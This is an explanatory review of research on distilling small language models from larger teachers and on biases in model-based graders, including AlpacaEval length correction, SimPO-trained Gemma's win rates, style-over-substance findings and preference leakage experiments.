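Gudibande and colleagues concluded in 2023 that broad imitation could close the gap only with much larger and more varied datasets than anyone had collected, and that developers would do better to build stronger base models. They limited this conclusion to the methods of the time, and they had not tried reinforcement learning or more careful ways of choosing the examples.

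### Students that copied the working

Small models now make large gains on answer-key tests after training on a large model's text. This change came with reasoning models, which write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. DeepSeek trained its model R1 by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, then fine-tuned smaller models on R1's output. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), these smaller models include Qwen-based ones with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which learned from about 800,000 examples. The paper also reports that DeepSeek found the fine-tuned models did better than small models it had trained directly by reinforcement learning.

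Much of the evidence comes from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works and a script can grade the answers. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student in *OpenThoughts*, and it solved 51% of the 2024 problems. GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the ChatGPT of 2023, solved 9%, according to DeepSeek's own report. GPT-4o did better on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 50% to the student's 33%.

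Guha and colleagues then built a better student from public data. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1.2 million traces from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model also made by Alibaba. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, trained a smaller student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on only 448,000 examples from a teacher in an unrelated family, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training. LiveCodeBench uses tests to check solutions to programming problems, and the two groups used different editions of it.

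| Student | Teacher | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-7B (Guha and colleagues) | QwQ-32B | 8.0 → 53.3 | 16.3 → 51.7 | 24.6 → 53.7 |
| DASD-4B-Thinking (Yan and colleagues) | gpt-oss-120b | 47.4 → 83.3 | 35.1 → 67.5 | 62.5 → 68.4 |

The second student also beat Nvidia's Nemotron-Ultra, which has 253 billion parameters, about 60 times as many. It won on AIME 2025, where Nemotron-Ultra scored 72.5%, and narrowly on an earlier edition of LiveCodeBench, by 69.3% to 68.1%. These scores don't depend on a grader's preference, so they show real capability at the tasks tested. But Nemotron-Ultra won on GPQA Diamond by 76.0% to 68.4%. Yan and colleagues point out that this test depends heavily on knowledge stored in a model's parameters, and a small model has fewer of them.

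### Why these students gained

The student models of 2023 and 2025 were trained in similar ways but imitated different kinds of text. ChatGPT conversations from 2023 mostly contain finished answers, so a student can learn from them what a good explanation looks like without learning how to arrive at one. The reasoning traces used in 2025 also contain intermediate steps, checks and abandoned attempts, so a student that imitates them has to work through part of the problem before it answers.

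Guha and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7, a large model, with different token budgets for thinking. It solved 18% of the AIME 2024 problems with no thinking tokens and 51% with almost 63,000, though its parameters had not changed. Small students can therefore gain a lot just by learning to reason at length. Comparing them with GPT-4o by size alone is a little misleading, because they write far more text for each answer.

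Guha and colleagues also shortened the traces to test what the student models learned from them. They removed passages of self-correction, which they located by phrases such as "wait", and this cut the average trace from 11,600 tokens to 300. A student trained on the shortened traces averaged 26% over four tests, compared with 51% for one trained on the full traces. Because the edit removed so much text, we can't tell whether the score fell from losing the phrases or the reasoning they introduce. When they instead kept only complete traces of up to about 2,000 tokens, the average was 34%, but this also left fewer training examples. Discarding traces with wrong answers brought no clear benefit, which suggests that the students were learning how to work through problems more than a set of correct solutions.

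Style is part of what the student models learn here too. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) finds that a student of R1 uses words with frequencies similar to R1's, especially logical connectors and expressions that sound like thinking aloud. Copied habits such as the closing summary made the 2023 models' answers look better, but a copied habit of stopping to check a calculation can make an answer correct. Shared style and capability are separate explanations of a high score in most of the cases here, but they partly overlap when the style is a method of solving problems.

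Three other differences complicate the comparison with 2023. The first is the amount of text. If the average trace length holds for all 1.2 million examples, Guha and colleagues trained on roughly 14 billion tokens, about 90 times the largest amount used in the imitation study. Small students seem to need that much. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's students with Qwen models of the same sizes trained on s1K, a carefully chosen set of about 1,000 traces. On a general mathematics test, the s1K student scored 87% to DeepSeek's 91% at 32 billion parameters, but only 43% to 82% at 1.5 billion. On AIME, the s1K students did much worse at every size.

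Base models had also improved, as Gudibande and colleagues had recommended. Yan and colleagues' student could solve nearly half of the AIME 2025 problems before training on its teacher's traces, so some of the gain may be ability that fine-tuning brought out, as with the 6,000 factual questions. But the effect also appears outside the Qwen family. When Guha and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100,000 of their examples, its score on AIME 2025 rose from almost nothing to 30%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 41%. Size also remains a limit. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), a base model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on traces from a teacher's own reinforcement learning, went from 39% to 62% on primary-school word problems but only from 2% to 5% on AIME. A 4-billion-parameter model with the same training reached 91% and 19%.

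Finally, part of the measured gain comes from students learning to finish their answers. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports that some student models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters rarely marked a final answer before they learned from the teacher. They kept writing until they reached the length limit, and the grading script counted the problem as wrong. For this reason, students with only their original training scored below chance on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Learning from the teacher raised the scores of all three sizes, but only the 4-billion-parameter student ended above chance. A rise from 15% to 25% on such a test could mean that a student has learned to pick an option without getting any better at science.

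### Still narrow

Recent student models imitate their teachers in a narrow range of subjects, but they train on a very large number of examples. Guha and colleagues' examples cover mathematics, programming and science, and the large gains are in those subjects. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which specialists in many fields wrote, the student scored 12.7% before training and 10.2% after. These results fit the 2023 finding that broad imitation does little for general knowledge better than they fit the pessimism many readers took from it.

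Agent tasks, in which a model operates a computer over many steps, show the same limit. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenThinker3-7B and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student on seven sets of such tasks, where they averaged 0.6% and 0.5%. Scores that low probably mean the models could not use the tools at all, whatever they knew about programming.

Training on the right kind of example again made a large difference. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned newer Qwen models on 100,000 recordings of GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, carrying out agent tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, where a model repairs real software and tests check the repair, the 8-billion-parameter student rose from 13% to 39% and the 32-billion one from 29% to 54%. The gains extended to some tasks they had not used in developing the method. On a set of hospital-record tasks, for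 example, the larger student rose from 7% to 48%, but on editing code in several programming languages it rose only from 29% to 32%.

Of the five teachers that Raoof and colleagues compared, GPT-5.3-Codex was the best at the tasks but produced the weakest student. On a 100-task sample of SWE-Bench Verified, its student solved 22%, compared with 28% for GLM-4.7's student and 33% for Kimi K2.5's. Guha and colleagues had already found, using reasoning traces, that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 despite scoring lower on several of the tests. A developer who picks the top-ranked model to write the training data may therefore end up with a weaker student.

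## A 9-billion-parameter chat model that beat GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval

Most chat requests have no answer key, so developers of small chat models kept reporting win rates from model graders. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google chat model with 9 billion parameters, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. OpenAI has not published GPT-4 Turbo's size, but it is almost certainly many times larger. After a correction for answer length, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the small model's answers 72.4% of the time. The same model ranked 25th in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers.

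### A win rate corrected for length

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, chosen to resemble what people typed into an early chatbot demo. For each, the grader receives the tested model's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. GPT-4 Turbo gets exactly 50% against itself, so any model above 50% has beaten it.

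Longer answers used to do much better. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%. They therefore estimated what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its opponent's, by fitting this formula to the grader's verdicts:

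P(model wins on prompt x) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · dₓ)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's general advantage over GPT-4 Turbo, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and dₓ describes how hard the prompt is for GPT-4 Turbo. The weights φ and ψ set how much length and difficulty affect this model's results. The tanh function levels off, so each extra sentence counts for less as the gap in length grows. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the probabilities over all the prompts. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranges only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it is asked for long or short answers.

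Length still has some effect on the corrected win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one 8-billion-parameter model's corrected win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to write. The formula also doesn't correct for headings, lists or tone, although Dubois and colleagues point out that similar terms could be added for them.

Length can't explain the Gemma result, however. The fine-tuned model's answers were about a tenth shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, and it won 65.9% of the time even without the length correction. With the correction, Google's original Gemma-2-9B-it already matched GPT-4 Turbo, at 51.1%, so fine-tuning added 21 points to a surprisingly high score. On the same measure, a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.0% and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 34.4%.

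Meng and colleagues also used Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical prompts. The grader is again GPT-4 Turbo, but the opponent is an older GPT-4. The grader writes its own answer first, then compares the two models' answers on a five-point scale, once in each order. Fine-tuning raised Gemma's win rate there from 40.8% to 59.1%.

### A student of GPT-4's scores

SimPO, short for simple preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Meng and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B-it write up to five answers to each prompt. A reward model called ArmoRM, which gives an answer a number for its quality, then scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the winner w and the lowest-scoring one the loser l. Training lowers this loss:

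−log logistic(β · log π(w | x) / |w| − β · log π(l | x) / |l| − γ)

Here π is the probability the student assigns to a whole answer, |w| and |l| are the answers' lengths in tokens, β is a scaling constant and γ is a margin. The loss falls as the winner's average log-probability per token rises above the loser's, and the margin pushes the student to keep a wide gap between the two. Without the division by length, students in similar experiments produced long, repetitive text. The pairs mattered more than the choice of method. Meng and colleagues also trained Gemma with an older method, direct preference optimization (DPO), and it still reached 67.8% on AlpacaEval 2.

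Gemma therefore learned from its own answers in this stage, not GPT-4's. GPT-4 influenced the training through the reward model, ArmoRM. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected about 256,000 answers from 17 models and had GPT-4 score each one for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used these scores to train ArmoRM. The UltraFeedback dataset supplied about 240,000 of roughly 585,000 rated examples, more than any other source. Another 35,000 came from HelpSteer, a dataset rated by 200 people in the United States.

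ArmoRM predicts 19 ratings, such as helpfulness and code readability, and a small network weights them according to the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained that network on pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and other datasets, some labelled by people. They also subtracted a penalty from each rating to keep it from rising with wordiness, which may be why Gemma's answers stayed fairly short. The underlying language model was an earlier reward model, which they left unchanged.

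Gemma is tied to the grader indirectly. GPT-4 scored answers, ArmoRM learned partly from those scores, Gemma learned to write answers that ArmoRM rated highly, and GPT-4 Turbo graded Gemma's answers. Li and colleagues' three kinds of tie all concern the model that wrote a student model's training text, so none of them fits this case. Gemma could have picked up GPT-4's preferences, mixed with those of human raters.

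### Why GPT-4 Turbo marked its own answers lower

Self-preference can't explain why GPT-4 Turbo, as grader, preferred Gemma's answers, because it would have made the grader favor its own. Family preference can't explain it either, since the opponent in both tests was an OpenAI model and Gemma is Google's. Collusion is no more likely, because a grader that recognized and favored its relatives would have helped the opponent. Any of these biases would have lowered Gemma's score.

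Graders sometimes prefer another model's answers to their own. Dubois and colleagues had three models each compare the same five models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. When Claude 3 Opus was the grader, its win rate was 43.3%, so it preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to its own. When GPT-4 Turbo was the grader, Claude's win rate was 40.4%. Claude may have favored itself by about three percentage points, but all three graders ranked the five models in the same order.

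A model can be better at choosing between two answers than at writing one. OpenAI presumably did not train GPT-4 Turbo to win as many as possible of the comparisons it grades. The student's training came closer to that goal, because it repeatedly favored the answer that a partial copy of GPT-4's preferences had ranked highest. A small model could then match the grader's preferences better than the grader's own answers do. The student's answers might also simply have improved.

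The human votes are evidence of some real improvement. Meng and colleagues used only automatic measures during development, then submitted the model to Chatbot Arena, where it ranked 25th in September 2024, compared with 36th for the original Gemma-2-9B-it. It ranked above every other model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. ArmoRM may also be a better guide to quality than GPT-4. On RewardBench, which tests graders on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, ArmoRM scored 89.0 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 84.2.

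But the Chatbot Arena votes don't support an improvement as large as the win rate suggests. Winning 72.4% of comparisons corresponds to a lead of about 168 points on the Elo scale, which converts win rates into ratings. If the student had led GPT-4 Turbo by that much in Chatbot Arena, the 24 models ranked above the student would have led GPT-4 Turbo by even more, which is hard to believe. Chatbot Arena visitors ask different questions from those in AlpacaEval, which could account for part of the gap.

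Tests with answer keys show no matching gain. The table includes scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) for Gemma and for a Llama model that Meng and colleagues trained with the same method and reward model. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 51.1 | 40.8 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
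| The same after SimPO | 72.4 | 59.1 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0 | 22.3 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| The same after SimPO | 53.7 | 36.5 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Gemma's knowledge and mathematics scores hardly changed, but Llama's mathematics score fell by 21 points as its win rate doubled. Training with smaller parameter updates raised Llama's AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 38.8% and left its mathematics score almost intact at 77.9%. The grader's verdicts did not reflect the large loss of skill that came with Llama's highest win rate.

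One of the paper's examples shows how a more attractive answer can be less accurate. Asked what language people speak in Argentina, GPT-4 Turbo gives a single paragraph about Spanish, the pronoun "vos" and the country's indigenous languages. An earlier SimPO-trained Llama model gives a numbered list covering pronouns, slang and pronunciation. The list is easier to read, as Meng and colleagues say, but it wrongly states that Argentines may pronounce "c" and "z" as "sh", a sound that Argentine Spanish uses for "ll" and "y".

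### How much style counts

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, examined whether this kind of trade is common. They worked mainly with models built on Llama-3-8B, some of which ranked above a version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard. They describe one such model's answers as "verbose, didactic, blandly polite".

In their first experiment, they rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions so that the grader judged correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style separately before giving an overall verdict. They repeated this with four graders, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Across the tested models, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score (1 is perfect). The average was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

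These correlations don't prove that style decides the verdict. The same grader gave all the scores in one reply, so a good general impression could have raised several at once. Feuer and colleagues analyzed 12,000 judgments and found that the scores for style, completeness and correctness mostly rise and fall together.

Their second experiment gives stronger evidence because it changes the answers. The researchers took the highest-scoring Llama model's responses and damaged them in different ways. For the version with factual errors, they changed one important fact in each response themselves. GPT-4o-mini wrote the other versions, with instructions to leave the factual claims alone, and was also the grader.

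| Change to the answers | Fall in Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, limited vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The grader penalized a wrong fact far less than an unpleasant tone, but the changes were not equally severe. In one printed example, the error is a single reversed piece of advice in a long answer about building a chatbot, whereas the sarcasm runs through nearly every line. Shortening an answer also removed tips and explanations that a reader might have wanted. GPT-4o-mini is a fairly weak grader, so it may have missed many of the errors. If so, it needs more knowledge or a reference answer; if it detected them but didn't penalize them, it needs different instructions. In either case, training a student model to score well with this grader does little to make it accurate.

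Feuer and colleagues then compared the grader's scores with results that don't depend on a grader's preferences. They combined 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with about 152,000 questions, and trained three fine-tuned models further on preferences from UltraFeedback, the dataset GPT-4 had scored. Every model's Arena-Hard score rose, in one case from 18.0 to 40.8. World knowledge fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points in all three. Instruction following rose slightly in two and fell in the third, and safety improved by 0.4 to 5.0 points. Training on GPT-4's preferences therefore raised scores from a GPT-4 grader much more than it raised anything else they measured.

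The first round of training, on example answers, produced a similar mismatch. The number of training examples accounted for 93% of the variation in world knowledge between models, 85% in instruction following and 76% in safety, but only 28% in Arena-Hard scores. A developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have missed most of the benefit of collecting more examples.

Human votes seem to track tests with known answers, such as those in LiveBench and HELM, somewhat better. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, while Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, had correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but the difference is consistent with Gemma's smaller rise under human votes. Later experiments on preference leakage measured the effect of style more directly by removing it from students' answers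 before grading.

### Agreement with human rankings

AlpacaEval's close agreement with Chatbot Arena is evidence in its favor. Dubois and colleagues found that correcting for length raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, where 1 means an identical order. But the leaderboard included models with win rates from about 2% to 50%, and it is easy to rank a very weak model below a very strong one. Even with a high correlation over that range, AlpacaEval can still be far off about one model, particularly one whose training pushed it toward answers the grader scores highly.

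*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this agreement with 18 models and 12 graders. When GPT-4 Turbo simply picked the better answer, its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.91 on AlpacaEval's prompts and 0.94 on Arena-Hard's. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B did almost as well, at 0.90 and 0.93, so the agreement doesn't depend on an OpenAI grader. Many smaller graders did much worse. Llama-2-7B's ranking on AlpacaEval's prompts had a slightly negative correlation with the human one.

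Gao and colleagues then kept only pairs of models that were close in the human ranking, leaving out pairs too close for the votes to separate. Agreement, which they measured as the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, fell sharply for almost every grader. With GPT-4o grading AlpacaEval's prompts, it dropped by 25 percentage points for pairs no more than about 40 rating points apart, roughly the gap between Qwen1.5-72B and an early GPT-4. This means about one more pair in eight was in the wrong order.

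Developers most often need to compare models of similar quality, such as two versions of a student fine-tuned from the same base model. They can't find a suitable grader just by checking how often it picks the better of two answers. Gao and colleagues found that graders that do well at this don't always produce the best rankings.

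## Swapping the grader in the preference leakage experiments

The TinyStories, Vicuna and fine-tuned Gemma evaluations relied mainly on GPT-4 graders, so we can't tell from their scores how much a tie to the grader helped. Measuring that requires keeping the students' answers fixed and changing the grader. Li and colleagues did this with three large models, each serving as both teacher and grader. They released the study in February 2025 and published a revised version at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

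### The same answers under three graders

Li and colleagues write preference leakage as an inequality between two graders of similar ability, J, which is related to the teacher, and J′, which is not:

E[S_J(y | x)] > E[S_J′(y | x)]

Here x is a prompt, y is the student's answer, S is a grader's score and E is the average over prompts and answers. Li and colleagues attribute the excess to "spurious features" of style, format and wording that the student inherits from its teacher.

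The three large models were GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Li and colleagues drew 30,000 prompts at random from the UltraFeedback dataset and had each model answer all of them. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B separately on each set of answers, which gave six students. They used the base versions of both models because the instruction-tuned versions might already have learned from another large model's text.

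Students built on the same base model then competed in pairs on the prompts of AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and all three large models graded every pair. The two students in a pair had the same size, original training and fine-tuning prompts, and differed only in which model had taught them.

### How the leakage score works

Li and colleagues summarize each pair in one number. Let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that model i's student wins when model j is the grader. The leakage score for teachers i and j is

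½ · [ (W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j) ]

where A(i) is the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j), and A(j) is the average of W(j, j) and W(j, i). Each fraction is the amount by which a student does better under its own teacher than under the two graders on average.

Suppose grader A picks its own student in 60% of pairs and grader B picks its own in 55%, with no ties. A's student then wins 60% under A and 45% under B, an average of 52.5%. B's student wins 40% under A and 55% under B, an average of 47.5%. Each student's win rate under its own teacher is 7.5 points above its average, so the score is (7.5/52.5 + 7.5/47.5)/2, or about 15%.

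If the two graders agreed completely, the score would be zero. When the students are evenly matched, the score is close to the percentage-point difference between the win rates the two graders give the same student (here 60 − 45 = 15). On AlpacaEval 2, for example, GPT-4o's Mistral student won 55.1% of comparisons against Gemini's under GPT-4o and 36.8% under Gemini, and the score was 18.4%. Panickssery and colleagues had used similar reasoning in 2024, when they noticed that two models' preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so on some articles both models must have preferred their own.

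The score measures how much the two graders disagree, and the main experiment doesn't measure which answer was actually better. In the 60-and-55 example, only B is biased if A's student deserves to win 60% of the time, and only A is biased if it deserves to win 45%. The score would be zero if both graders overrated the same student equally. The score therefore doesn't quite match the definition, which requires a comparison with an unrelated grader, because both graders have a student in the contest.

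The arithmetic can also exaggerate some differences. The leakage score rises when one student is much better than the other, because a few points are a large fraction of a small win rate. The score also ignores ties, which Arena-Hard allows and AlpacaEval 2 does not. In the raw results that Li and colleagues published in 2025, Gemini graded 39.8% of the Arena-Hard comparisons between GPT-4o's Mistral student and its own as ties. The leakage score for that pair is 28.7%, but it falls to about 18%, almost the same as on AlpacaEval 2, if each tie counts as half a win for both students. For the Qwen students, it falls from 37.1% to about 26%. Much of the gap between the benchmarks therefore comes from how the score handles ties, though Li and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard shows more leakage because its questions are harder or of different types.

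### Most of the shift comes from Gemini

The table gives the leakage scores from the main experiment, in percent.

| Students | Teachers and graders | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1 | 19.8 | 16.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1 | 18.6 | 27.9 |
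| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4 | 18.4 | 21.9 |

The high scores are unlikely to be due to chance. Li and colleagues resampled the 500 Arena-Hard prompts 10,000 times, and the scores for both pairs that include Gemini stayed clearly above zero. The wording of the grader's instructions affects the scores more. With reworded instructions, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and rose from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard. A repeat of the experiment in Chinese with a different student gave an average of 32.1%, compared with 25.7% for that student in English.

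Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but both pairs with high scores include Gemini. Their raw results help locate the bias, because in every pair one of the three graders has no student. The next table shows the first-named Mistral student's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, under each grader.

| Students compared | GPT-4o grades | Gemini grades | Llama grades |
|---|---|---|---|
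| GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 55.1 | 36.8 | 49.5 |
| Llama's against Gemini's | 43.1 | 22.6 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4o's against Llama's | 61.6 | 65.8 | 60.3 |

In the first row, Llama is the outside grader and scores the two students almost equally. Compared with Llama, GPT-4o gives its own student about 6 points more, and Gemini gives its own about 13 more. In the second row, GPT-4o is the outside grader. Gemini gives its own student 20 points more than GPT-4o does, while Llama rates its own student slightly lower than GPT-4o does. The Qwen students show the same pattern, with Gemini giving its own student 13 points more than the outside grader does in one pairing and 24 more in the other. Outside graders have biases too, so these differences are only rough estimates of bias, but Gemini's are by far the largest.

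Li and colleagues also had three trained annotators compare the Mistral students' answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions, with the majority deciding. The annotators preferred Gemini's student to GPT-4o's on 47% of the questions, while Gemini preferred it on 60%. The annotators preferred Gemini's student to Llama's on 64%, and Gemini did on 83%. GPT-4o preferred its own student to Gemini's on 58%, compared with 53% for the annotators. With only 100 questions, chance could easily explain the five-point gap between GPT-4o and the annotators, but it is less likely to explain Gemini's 19-point gap in the comparison with Llama's student. However, Gemini also chose Llama's student over GPT-4o's much less often than the annotators did, and that comparison didn't involve Gemini's student. Some of Gemini's apparent favoritism may therefore be a tendency to mark down Llama-style answers.

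The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama remains unexplained. In 2025 Li and colleagues proposed that GPT-4o favors Llama models and therefore their students too. They cited older comparisons in which GPT-4 chose Llama 2 over other models 79.5% of the time, compared with 73.6% for people. Their data fit this explanation poorly, because GPT-4o preferred its own student to Llama's in more than 60% of the AlpacaEval comparisons, about as often as the other two graders did. The 2026 version of the paper omits the explanation.

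The later version adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a teacher and grader, which makes the puzzle harder. Claude's leakage score with Llama is also close to zero, at −3.5% for the Mistral students and 0.9% for the Qwen ones. If scores were close to zero because the graders preferred the same answers, GPT-4o and Claude should also score close to zero with each other, but their scores are 10.4% and 11.7%. Perhaps Llama doesn't favor its own students, so a pair that includes Llama scores high only when the other grader is strongly biased. That would fit the comparisons with outsiders fairly well, but it doesn't explain why Llama would differ from the other three.

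Later work on other tasks and newer models also finds that graders vary a lot. *LeMat-Synth* (2025) had four models extract laboratory procedures from scientific papers and grade one another's extractions. Gemini 3 Flash scored its own extractions 1.28 points higher than the others', but correcting for quality with human scores reduced the gap to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 showed almost no preference for their own work, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was slightly harsher on its own. Quality rather than bias therefore explained two thirds of the strongest raw preference, which is a good reason to be careful with leakage scores that lack this correction.

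A model can also benefit from a tie to the author of the test. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked 21 graders on pairs of conversations written by GPT-5.5, then again on pairs written by Claude Opus 4.7. In the second ranking, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote neither set, came first both times. The other graders' ranks changed little.

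### What makes leakage stronger or weaker

Li and colleagues then varied one condition at a time, mostly with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the pair that averaged 23.6%.

Li and colleagues first looked at the size of the student. In 2025, with only two base models, they reported more leakage in larger students and suggested that a larger model is better at memorizing its teacher's hidden preferences. With 13 base models, they concluded that smaller students show more leakage. The average leakage score fell from 26.8% to 23.4% between the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 students, and from 31.8% to 25.6% between the 0.6-billion and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 students. They now suggest that a very small model can learn only recurring features, such as format. The trend is weak, though, and the highest score, 35.4%, belongs to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 student, which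 scored above two smaller students from the same series. Students of every size they tried showed substantial leakage.

The share of the teacher's text in the training data has a clearer effect. Li and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 examples and replaced some of the teacher's answers with text written by people or by various other models. The score rose steadily as the teacher's share increased from 10% to 100%, and they found no threshold below which leakage disappears. A developer who uses a related model for only a small part of the training data can therefore still expect a small bias.

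They also tested weaker ties between teacher and grader.

| Tie between teacher and grader | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher is a student of the grader, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher is a student of the grader, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the first Mistral students, which have 7 billion parameters, wrote the training answers for a new set of Mistral students. GPT-4o and Gemini then graded the new students, and the bias was almost as strong as before, even though these students had not been trained directly on either grader's text. This makes it harder to check a student for ties to its grader, because the developer may know which model wrote the training data but not which model's output that writer was trained on.

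The last two rows suggest that a developer can remove most of the bias by choosing a more distantly related grader. Li and colleagues replaced the graders with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the same-series test, and with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro in the other test. But the second pair are also weaker graders. Two graders that chose at random would each give every student about 50%, so their leakage score would be zero. Some of the fall to 2.8% may therefore come from less consistent grading, and a developer who made the same swap would get less information as well as less bias.

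The training method also made a large difference. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers gave the 23.6%. For a second group of students, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on text written by people. The fine-tuned model then produced two answers to each prompt, the teacher picked the better one, and DPO trained the student on those choices. These students were trained on the teacher's choices but not on its text, and their score was only 5.2%. A third group had no training on the teacher's text and was only given four of its answers as examples in the prompt, and their score was −2.7%.

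The 5.2% figure is relevant to the fine-tuned Gemma model that beat GPT-4 Turbo, because Gemma learned from a reward model trained partly on GPT-4's scores. Training on a grader's verdicts seems to pass on much less of its preferences than training on its text, at least when the student model is trained on just two of its own answers per prompt. Gemma's developers chose the best and worst of up to five answers, which selects more strongly for the scorer's preferences, so Gemma may have absorbed more of them.

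Leakage also depends on the type of question. In the 2025 version by Li and colleagues, the leakage score was 7.7% for mathematics, 16.5% for business, 21.0% for writing and 31.4% for programming. Mathematics questions usually have one right answer, which leaves less room for taste. Li and colleagues group programming with writing as subjects where many answers are acceptable. That may be true of how code looks, but developers can run code to check whether it works, so they could often do without a grader's opinion in the subject with the most leakage.

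### Removing the style

To test how much of the leakage comes from shared style, Li and colleagues had a small model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the students' answers before grading. One rewrite neutralized style, such as tone, sentence rhythm and punctuation habits. Another neutralized the format, and a third swapped synonyms and reordered phrases. All three were meant to keep the content. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a grader because Google had withdrawn the older model. The table shows the leakage scores in percent.

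| Answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5 | 18.8 | 2.3 |
| Style removed | 9.0 | 14.6 | 3.3 |
| Format removed | 9.8 | 14.5 | 1.9 |
| Wording changed | 11.2 | 18.2 | 2.4 |

For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing the style cut the leakage score almost in half. For Llama and Gemini, it cut the score by less than a quarter, and changing the wording did almost nothing. Style and format therefore explain a good part of the leakage in the first pair but rather little in the second. The rest may come from features that survive a rewrite, such as which points an answer covers. Li and colleagues removed only one kind of feature at a time, so removing style, format and wording together might have lowered the scores further.

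The rewriting may also have reduced the scores in other ways. Qwen put every answer into its own style, which makes two answers more alike and pushes verdicts toward an even split. An 8-billion-parameter model can also introduce mistakes. A control in which Qwen rewrote the answers but kept their original style would show how much of the drop comes from rewriting itself.

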